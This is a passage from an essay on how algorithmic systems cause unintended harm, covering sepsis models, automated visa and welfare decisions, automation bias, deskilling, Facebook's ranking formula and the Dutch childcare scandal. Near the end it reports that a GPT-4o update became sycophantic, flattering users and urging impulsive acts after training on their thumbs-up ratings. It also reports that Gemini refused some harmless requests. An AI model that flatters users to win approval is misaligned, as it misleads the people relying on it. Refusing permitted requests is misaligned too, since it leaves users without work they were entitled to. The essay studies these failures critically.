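Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, used the second. Habit may be one reason some have not switched, though retraining and testing a new model also take staff time.

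### The portability trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2019 paper by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four co-authors, named the "portability trap", the failure to understand that an algorithm designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. The paper traced this failure to how programmers learn to work. They are taught to value reusable code and to sort problems by their technical form, so choosing whom to hire and choosing whom to release on bail can both look like classification tasks, a description that omits the differences between the two situations.

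In Merton's account of habit, people err because they stop deliberating. Professionals can fall into the trap Selbst and his co-authors describe even when they deliberate in the usual way, because they have learned to regard ignoring the setting as good practice.

The second sepsis model's performance can depend heavily on local details. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have needed one of 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or get far too many alerts. The model also cannot predict reliably in the first hour without the result of a standard blood test, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. These percentages depend on how quickly a hospital draws blood and gets the results, which a designer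 elsewhere would have little reason to consider.

People outside computing make similar mistakes. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing told regulators a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX 8, although the subsystem differed between the two aircraft in important ways that pilots were not told about. Fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues attribute the decision to business pressure, however, so it may be as much an example of Merton's immediate interests as of habit.

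Reuse can still be reasonable. Medicine depends on hospitals using treatments discovered elsewhere, and an AUROC of 0.86 per patient at Tufts suggests that even a model without local retraining can rank patients fairly well in a new place. The error is treating success elsewhere as proof that a system will work in the new setting. A deployer can guard against this by listing what must be the same in both places for the earlier evidence to apply, and then checking those things.

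### Home care in Arkansas

A sound measure in a familiar setting can still give wrong results if the software contains mistakes. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give people with disabilities, based on their answers to a health questionnaire. Many recipients lost a large part of their hours although their health and needs had not changed since the previous year. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the software mishandled major conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. Despite repeated complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

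In Merton's terms this was an error in carrying out an action, and it was probably the easiest of the three to detect at launch. The agency could have compared each person's new hours with the previous year's. That would have exposed the cuts, though officials might have taken them for a correction of earlier generosity. If the written rules were clear enough, the agency could have done a stronger check by working out some cases by hand and comparing the answers with the software's. If 19% of results were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have had a more than 98% chance (1 − 0.81²⁰) of containing at least one error.

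### Required and realistic performance

Checks like these come after the system is built. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) propose comparing, before that stage, how well a model must perform to be useful and safe at a task with how well it can realistically perform, given the data and the difficulty of the problem. If the required performance is higher than the realistic performance, they argue, the idea itself may be flawed. Moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail, because users can guess the garbled words, but not for a court transcript.

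At Tufts, about 33 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The sepsis model caught 62% of these, or about 20, but it also flagged 12.4% of the other 967, producing about 120 false alarms. If staff would tolerate at most three false alarms for every true one (an illustrative limit), the model could raise only about 60. Its false alarm rate would have to fall by half, to around 6%, without missing any more sepsis cases.

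That is realistic at some hospitals but not others. In Wong and colleagues' study, at the threshold that caught 60% of cases, about a quarter of the patients flagged at Emory and at Oregon Health & Science University had sepsis, which just meets the invented standard. At Michigan the share was 13%. A hospital could have estimated its share before buying the software because it knew roughly how common sepsis was among its patients, but it would also have needed an honest estimate of the model's accuracy.

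Saxena and colleagues developed their approach from 774 cases: 261 groups of similar harmful incidents, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. They drew risk factors, such as poor data, from these cases and arranged them in seven matrices where a team can locate a proposed system. The collection cannot show how often mismatches cause harm, because the researchers selected the harmful cases for having a mismatch. They also knew how those cases had ended, so hindsight may have biased their analysis. They tried the method on six further case studies and call that assessment preliminary.

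The method also depends on how a team describes the task. Saxena and colleagues define performance as meeting a human need, and the care-management algorithm fell short by that standard. But a team that described its task as forecasting medical spending would have found that the algorithm did this well, and would have seen no mismatch.

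## Error about people: how reviewers, users and staff respond

A system can measure the right thing accurately and still do harm because its designers misjudged how people would respond to it. They may wrongly expect reviewers to catch the system's mistakes, staff to keep their skills, or professionals to treat its score as one opinion among several. In Merton's terms, this misjudgment is an error of inference.

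### The voice check on English tests

In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast footage of organised cheating at two British centres where visa applicants sat an English test called the TOEIC. Stand-ins took the speaking test for the candidates, and invigilators read out the answers to the multiple-choice papers. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit behind the test, responded by using voice recognition to search its recordings for voices that appeared under more than one name. It had never used voice recognition on this test before, so it had two trained listeners check each match.

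According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), the software flagged 58,464 of the 66,471 tests taken in Britain and abroad, or 88%. The listeners confirmed 33,735 of these matches and had at least some doubt about the other 42%. ETS then reclassified some results to fit the pattern at each test centre, and declared 58% of the British tests invalid and 39% questionable. ETS therefore still considered 97% of the British tests suspect after the human check, a figure that Hoffmann wrongly gives as the share that the software flagged.

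The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, cancelled the visas of people with invalid results. By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, about 2,500 of them by force. Some may have left for unrelated reasons.

Hoffmann thinks automation bias and anchoring probably influenced the listeners. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Anchoring is the tendency to start from the machine's answer and not move far from it. The listeners' record only partly fits this explanation, since people who simply deferred to the software would probably not have rejected 42% of its matches.

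Judges have also come to trust the voice evidence more. The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), a guide for its caseworkers, quotes a 2022 ruling in which the Upper Tribunal re-examined the evidence and called the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable". A 2024 ruling also found that cheating had been widespread. The Home Office was a party to both cases and chose the quotations, but its critics at the National Audit Office also thought large-scale cheating likely. About 92% of the people with invalid results had scored as fluent speakers, as would be expected if hired stand-ins had taken the tests.

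It is much less clear how many innocent people the process caught. ETS ran no pilot or control group for this test. The Home Office cancelled visas for two years before it asked an expert in speaker identification how many matches might be wrong. He started from the 2% error rate in a pilot on a similar test and reasoned that the listeners' strictness would have brought the rate well below 1%. An expert for the National Union of Students had testified that human voice analysis, even at its best, has an error rate of about 20%.

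A rough calculation shows how much depends on the listeners. Suppose that 2% of the flagged tests, or 1,169, were false matches, and that each listener wrongly confirmed 20% of those. If the two listeners' mistakes were independent, the number of false matches that got past both would be:

1,169 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 47

If the two listeners made the same mistakes, because the audio was poor or both trusted the software, the second would add nothing and about 234 false matches would get through. Automation bias therefore matters even with two reviewers, because it makes their mistakes coincide. If the listeners could not tell true matches from false ones and rejected 42% at random, about 675 false matches would remain. Neither expert knew how well the listeners had performed, so neither could say which case was closest to the truth.

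Reviewers also catch only the kind of mistake they are looking for. Some students who obtained their recordings heard a stranger's voice, which could mean that a stand-in had taken the test or that somebody had attached the wrong file to their name. A listener comparing two voices could not have told which had happened. The 2022 tribunal considered ETS's record-keeping and found no good reason to doubt the results in general. But when the Home Office analysed the first 385 appeals it had lost, it found that the appellant had proved their innocence in 17% of them and that cheating remained unproven in another 57%.

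### Automation bias in experiments

Experiments measure automation bias more directly than cases like this one, because the researchers know when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but accuracy among the most experienced still fell from 82% to 46%.

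Showing people why a model reached its answer may not protect them from its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

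Training is another common proposal. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Doctors who saw chatbot advice with errors planted in half the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw advice without errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect of the bad advice, but it did not eliminate it.

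Both remedies can backfire. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations made people's biases worse, and other research in which people who knew more about AI distrusted it so much that their decisions became less accurate. A deployer therefore can't assume that explanations or training have made reviewers reliable. It can test them by inserting known mistakes into the material they review and counting how many they catch, as airports do by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

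### Who reviewed the Kenwood alert

Human reviewers did catch the mistake at Kenwood High School, though some accounts suggest otherwise. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which classified 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, listed "no human confirmation step before an armed response" as a contributing cause of this one. Four students sued the school district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. Their complaint, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026), alleges that school officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

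According to a statement from Baltimore County Public Schools, three people reviewed the alert: the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager, and a school safety facilitator from the county police. They cancelled it eleven minutes before the principal reported it. The district has an interest in this version, but its opponents accept that the alert was cancelled. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the students' complaint alleges the principal failed to acknowledge the cancellation notice and sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original footage.

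Matthews writes that monitoring staff at Omnilert had already looked at the Kenwood image and passed it on. According to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023), the district chose in 2023 to outsource the checking of alerts to the company. According to the complaint, the software had put the probability of a firearm at 90%. That figure may have swayed the monitoring staff, but they may also have been cautious for good reason, since people could die if a gun is missed, while a needless alert to the school's safety office normally takes only a few minutes to deal with.

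The district wrongly expected that staff who received alerts only "for awareness" would not act on them. A principal who learns there may be a gun outside the school and does nothing takes a frightening risk. The inspector general found that the procedures let staff pass a cancelled alert to the police as a possible active threat. About a week after the incident, before those findings came out, the district promised to cover the alerts in annual safety training and said that administrators would take any concerns directly to senior safety or school officials.

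Reminders still work only if a worried person remembers the procedure and notices the cancellation. Withholding alerts from principals until a reviewer has validated them would be more dependable, but principals would lose a minute or two of warning when a gun was real.

### Rare guns and frequent alarms

Reviewers in a system like this will see mostly false alarms even if the software is extremely accurate, because guns in schools are so rare. Suppose that one camera image in a million shows a real gun, that the software never misses one, and that it raises a false alarm on one harmless image in 100,000. Ten million images would then produce:

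- 10 alerts about real guns
- about 100 false alarms

The software raises ten false alarms for each real gun, so only one alert in eleven is genuine, even though it is right about 99.999% of harmless images. If guns were ten times rarer, the same software would raise a hundred false alarms for each real gun.

The proportion in Baltimore County was much lower. Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the software's detections, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded needed the police. If the discarded alerts were all harmless, the police were needed for fewer than one in 2,500 detections (4% × 1% = 0.04%). Matthews cautions that not all the remaining alerts were mistakes, because some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

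These figures also make the software's 90% hard to interpret. If such scores were typical and meant what they appear to mean, most forwarded alerts would have needed the police. Someone who sees the score but not the record of past alerts is likely to overestimate the danger.

Omnilert could reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 is suing the company because its software allegedly failed to detect the attacker's handgun. Many false alarms may be acceptable if the deployer plans for reviewers who almost never see a real threat and may start to cancel alerts out of habit.

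### Skills without practice

Putting a person in charge of catching the machine's mistakes also assumes that the person can still do the job unaided. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of an automated plant have to take over when the machine cannot cope, but people lose skills they do not practise. The operator may therefore be least prepared for the situations that demand the most skill.

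People's attention can lapse as well as their skill. Hoffmann reports that US road safety investigators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system handed control back less than one second before impact. Even a perfectly practised driver could have done little in that time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which people stopped supervising AI agents while the agents were still performing as expected.

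Some of the most discussed evidence that skills themselves decline comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the software's help, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

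The researchers compared unassisted examinations in the three months before and after the introduction. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

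In a comment published with the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London treated it as the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London was more doubtful. He pointed out that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and suggested that a heavier workload might have tired the doctors.

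The assisted examinations give some support to Osmani's doubts. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such software has generally raised detection, so something else, such as fatigue or a change in the patients, may have lowered detection both with and without it. In that case the part due to lost skill would be smaller than six points, perhaps much smaller. It is also possible that doctors had become less careful even with the software on. A comparison with similar centres that had not yet adopted AI would have helped, because the software could not have caused any change in their detection rate over the same months.

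The study also cannot distinguish lost skill from a change in attention. A doctor who is used to seeing growths marked on the screen may search less actively when the software is off. If so, a reminder or a few unassisted sessions might restore performance quickly, whereas lost skill would probably take longer to rebuild. A hospital that switches the software off from time to time could at least monitor how well its doctors perform without it before an outage occurs.

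Experiments with students give cleaner evidence on a related problem, whether people learn a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey. Compared with a control group, pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. IBTimes UK's *Major Study Reveals 20% Exam Score Drop Among Students* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 26,000 Chinese students who used AI for homework. These findings suggest that designers can influence how much people learn while using a system, though they don't show that experienced doctors lose skills they already have.

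### A score that doctors fear to ignore

People can also follow a machine's advice without believing it. NarxCare analyses American prescription records and gives doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids or overdosing on them. Its provider says the score should inform decisions about care, not automate them. Hoffmann explains that many prescribers do not feel free to treat it that way, because many states require them to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can search the data without a warrant to build cases against doctors and patients.

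A doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high risk score leaves a record of having ignored a warning, and could lose their licence. If the doctor refuses, the patient is left in pain, and the doctor will seldom have to justify the decision. According to Hoffmann, prescribers have protected themselves by relying heavily on the scores, and patients with chronic pain or several severe illnesses have struggled to get medication they need.

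The journalist Maia Szalavitz described one such patient in *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (Wired, 2021). The woman had endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb, and her high score apparently reflected drugs that vets had prescribed for her dogs. A doctor could have discovered this quickly by asking her about the prescriptions, but the score would have stayed on her record, and the doctor would still have feared having to defend overriding it.

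NarxCare's overall harm is hard to measure. American doctors were already prescribing fewer opioids after 2012 under pressure from regulators, insurers and prosecutors, so the tool cannot account for the whole decline. Some of the decline was also intended, since careless prescribing had contributed to many deaths. The harm is the loss of treatment among patients who needed it, and measuring that would require comparing similar patients in places that adopted the tool at different times.

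Automation bias and self-protection can look the same from outside, because in both cases a professional follows the machine, but they need different remedies. Training a doctor to question the score may help if the doctor trusts it too much, but not if the doctor already thinks it is wrong and follows it out of fear. That doctor needs some assurance that a documented medical reason for overriding the score will count as a defence.

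## Urgent interests and basic values that stop inquiry

Designers and deployers sometimes have the knowledge and skill to foresee a harm but do not look for it because something else matters more to them. In Merton's account, this can be an immediate interest, such as reversing a fall in user numbers, or a basic value, such as a duty to stop fraud.

Urgent interests and basic values can be hard to tell apart from outside, so it helps to ask what would have changed the decision-makers' minds. People pursuing an interest should drop a plan once they learn it won't bring the result they want, but people acting on a value may carry on regardless because they believe the act is required of them. In the records, an interest usually appears as a target and arguments about what might endanger it, while a value often appears as a refusal to make exceptions. Most organisations have both motives, so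 the answer is usually a matter of degree.

### A more agreeable ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI wanted the model's personality to feel more intuitive and effective, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account it published within days. Instead the model became sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

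OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, several "reward signals" score them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

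Changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. Which reply scores higher overall depends on how much weight each signal has.

| Weight on the main signal | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.40 | 6.60 |
| 75% | 7.25 | 6.75 |
| 65% | 6.95 | 7.05 |

If three changes each reduce the main signal's weight by five percentage points, the frank reply still wins when any one change is tested alone, but the flattering reply wins when all three go into the same update. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and real training involves many more than two signals.

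OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before launch. Its evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some of the experts who chat with each new model before release said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. It launched the new version on the strength of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

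OpenAI trusted its A/B test results more than it should have. The tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get good ratings of the same kind. A model trained to please raters will probably please them in a test too, so a favourable result was poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

This could have been the pull of an immediate interest or a plain error of inference from incomplete tests. OpenAI came close to Merton's wording when it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not mention a deadline or pressure from competitors in either account, but a company would have little reason to volunteer that. The best evidence for interest is that the testers' unease gave OpenAI a reason to investigate further, which would probably have meant a short delay, and it let the users' approval settle the question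 instead. There was some ignorance too, since OpenAI wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The company corrected the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as expected, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let volunteers try some versions first, and to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

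### What a reward leaves out

Improving one measure can damage what it leaves out. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Tying pay to a measured task gives the worker a reason to work harder, but also a reason to take attention away from everything else. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills.

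Suppose that a teacher on a fixed salary spends ten hours a week preparing lessons, five on test skills and five on curiosity. Suppose also that neither is much use without the other, so that the value to pupils is the two numbers multiplied together:

5 × 5 = 25

A bonus for test scores persuades the teacher to put in twelve hours, ten on test skills and two on curiosity:

10 × 2 = 20

The teacher now works a fifth longer and spends twice as much time on the measured task, yet the pupils are worse off. If the values of the two kinds of teaching had been independent and simply added together, the bonus would have raised the total from 10 to 12. A strong reward for a measured task therefore does the most damage when the neglected task is needed to make the measured one worthwhile.

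Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. In some conditions, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if good measures exist and workers respond to them. They also concluded that the employer can instead give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

The comparison with a worker is loose, because a language model or ranking algorithm does not get tired or have to divide its attention. The trade-off still arises when one output has to serve several purposes. A reply cannot both flatter someone about a bad plan and be frank about it, and if training rewards only the user's approval, it will favour flattery.

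### Facebook's points for interaction

In 2017, people on Facebook commented, liked and reshared less than before, and the company feared they might eventually leave. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees, would favour "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that contact with other people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found both motives in internal company material. In a training video, an employee cited an "ethical duty" to users and business reasons for the change.

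Facebook's staff had little more than a month to design the formula, as Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and studied experiments on whether extra likes and comments led people to post more. They settled on these points:

- a like: 1
- a reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text: 5
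- a reply to an event invitation: 15
- a comment, message or reshare of some substance, which could mean as little as five different words: 30

They could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people involved merely belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

The formula scored kind and cruel comments the same way. If ten strangers each left one sufficiently long angry comment, the post earned 90 points (10 × 30 × 0.3), more than 80 friends' likes would have earned at full weight. The researcher Jenna Burrell told Metz that Facebook's survey work looked limited because the document describing it mentioned no questions about the content of posts or comments. According to Nieman Lab (2021), one Facebook employee raised a related worry, asking "to play devil's advocate" what would happen to the News Feed if reactions counted five times as much as likes.

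The change achieved much of what the company wanted. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But by the summer of 2018, many were telling Facebook's surveys that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the most divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed had recently lost traffic and had an interest in the matter, but a Facebook researcher found in November 2018 that its links attracted more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

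It is harder to establish whether the formula made politics angrier. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50% to 80% negative, but parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their own tactics. A firm counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but its count began before the change, during a crisis over Catalan independence. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that the formula rewarded posts that started arguments, and that some publishers and parties noticed and adapted.

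Facebook's response to its own findings is the clearest sign of what drove the decision. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared through long chains of users. Early tests of a similar change, limited to health and civic topics, had reduced the spread of false content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the interaction score. The company had introduced the score partly for users' well-being, but it would now reject a change meant to protect users if that change materially affected the score. Facebook knew about the harm by then, yet it did not plan until autumn 2020 to cut the value of the "angry" reaction, already down from 5 points to 1.5, to zero.

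Facebook had in a sense followed Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to divide the tasks by making a separate "integrity" team responsible for the quality of content. The division could not work as the theory intends because both teams were changing the same feed. Whenever they disagreed, the integrity team's proposals were at a disadvantage because they reduced interaction by a measurable amount and their benefits were much harder to measure.

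Staff scheduling raises a similar problem. In 2014 Jodi Kantor described in The New York Times how Starbucks used software to match staffing to expected demand. Avoiding idle staff and long queues is a sensible aim, but baristas received irregular hours at short notice, and one single mother in San Diego struggled to arrange care for her son. Starbucks promised changes soon after the article appeared. The company could have seen the problem without new research, because its rosters recorded how much each person's hours varied.

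### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

About 583,000 Dutch households receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For years the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their allowances and demanded large sums back. Some families broke up under the strain, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. A rigid law, harsh enforcement and a risk-scoring model all contributed in different ways, though the affair is often described as a scandal about an algorithm.

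The law came first. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, recounts that the cabinet refused. The cabinet effectively argued that the tax authority had so many benefits to pay that it had to operate like a machine, and that exceptions would get in the way. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

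The tax authority itself, however, chose the harshest rule. Under its "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had missed a signature or failed to pay part of their own contribution had to repay the allowance for the whole year. In 2009 the authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether this was allowed. He thought a proportionate reduction was possible and called the strict reading "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading because it thought it was dealing with fraud, and the Council of State let the decision stand.

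According to a summary from the University of Antwerp, the law barred officials from applying proportionality. Later events fit better with the committee's view that the law did not explicitly require an all-or-nothing approach. The Council of State ended that approach in October 2019, two months before the cabinet introduced proportionate payments.

The all-or-nothing rule could turn a small mistake into a large debt. Suppose a parent had received €9,600 over a year and had failed to pay €300 of their own contribution. Tax officials proposed in 2014 that the authority reclaim only the unpaid contribution, here €300. Under all or nothing, the parent owed the full €9,600, or €400 a month over the standard 24 months. Parents whom officials suspected of malice or gross negligence could not arrange a slower schedule, and officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for one on those grounds.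 The poorest families received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest demands.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes the model as a system that scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy, which is not the same as fraud. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators, including Dutch citizenship, and selected applications for officials to check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*). It later fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for unlawful processing of personal data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

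The model influenced which parents were scrutinised, while the law and its enforcement determined what happened to those with an error in their file. The tax authority also scrutinised many parents without using the model. In 2013 it set up a team, CAF, to pursue people who organised large-scale fraud. When the team suspected a childcare organisation, officials could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it. Senior officials assumed that 80% of such parents were in the wrong and 20% in the right, but the committee found no figures to support this. In one case, CAF 11, the authority kept pursuing parents after investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the organisation.

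The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared how each process selected people of foreign and Dutch descent, and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published an account of the results. In 2014, the model's odds of selecting a person of foreign descent were 8.4 times its odds of selecting a person of Dutch descent. For the CAF team, the ratio was 16.1. These ratios do not adjust for income or family circumstances, so they cannot isolate the effect of nationality. But they suggest that a large disparity would have remained without the model.

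The model and the officials also influenced each other. According to Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, until 2019 the tax authority trained and tested its risk models using data from its list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years, and any new signal about them during that time led to another check. Staff at the debt collection centre misread a ticked box marked "1x1" as proof of fraud, when colleagues had ticked it only to show that a case needed further assessment.

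In May 2026 a state commission recommended halting data-driven profiling until safeguards are in place, NL Times reported. A halt would stop the use of the model but would not change a rule like "all or nothing".

### Fraud as a question of principle

Few people asked what the demands were doing to families, partly because of a fraud scandal. In the spring of 2013, the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to claim Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. The responsible state secretary told tax officials in person that enough was enough. A committee of ministers under the prime minister then called for a hard line using every available method. Later that year the ministers wrote that errors were different from deliberate fraud and that penalties should be proportionate, but this had almost no effect on the tax authority, which was already pursuing fraud aggressively.

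Stopping fraud is a worthy aim, and the gang had shown that the benefits system was easy to cheat. A second inquiry, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that the trouble came when officials stopped separating fraud from mistakes. Someone who believes every error is an attempt to cheat will regard leniency as a failure of duty and see little point in asking what a penalty does to the person who pays it.

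Officials also had a financial motive, which is an interest in Merton's sense. In 2013 the tax authority's benefits department received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recovered the sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. The 2024 inquiry found that such arrangements gave officials a reason to look for fraud even where there was none. In any decision taken after 2013, this motive is hard to separate from officials' belief in the policy. But the authority had sought approval for all or nothing in 2009, and parents at a childcare organisation called De Appelbloesem were already facing full repayment in 2012. The funding arrangement therefore probably reinforced a policy that officials already thought was right.

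Some people did see the harm. In August 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry advised that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents whom a provider had misled with offers of free childcare. In that respect, the scandal resembles Robodebt, an Australian scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, in which officials also received warnings.

The effort to compensate the victims may have repeated the pattern with a different value. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC. The government had expected several thousand victims but compensated 44,000 people. According to NRC's sources, at least 20,000 were not victims. They qualified on the grounds that the tax authority had stopped their allowance without sending a letter that would have let them respond, but its own records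 showed that many had received one. At €30,000 or more each, the mistaken payments would come to at least €600 million.

NRC's sources say that the responsible politicians knew about the letter records and blocked their use, partly because using them did not "fit the background of the recovery operation". The government had treated parents unfairly once and was determined not to do so again. The finance ministry replied that nobody could tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file, and that it had decided to believe parents who said they had received no letter. That choice was defensible at first, when many people assumed that the records were incomplete. Refusing to check whether they were is much harder to defend. If NRC's account is right, officials went from disbelieving parents on principle to believing them on principle, and persisted in both practices despite internal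 warnings.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's trouble with Gemini in February 2024 was far less serious, and the evidence that a value caused it is weaker. At the start of that month, Google let people use the chatbot to generate pictures of people. It suspended the feature three weeks later, after users shared historically absurd results, including people of colour in German uniforms from the Nazi era.

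Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. Google therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for a specific type of person ("a white veterinarian with a dog") or for people in a particular culture or period. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

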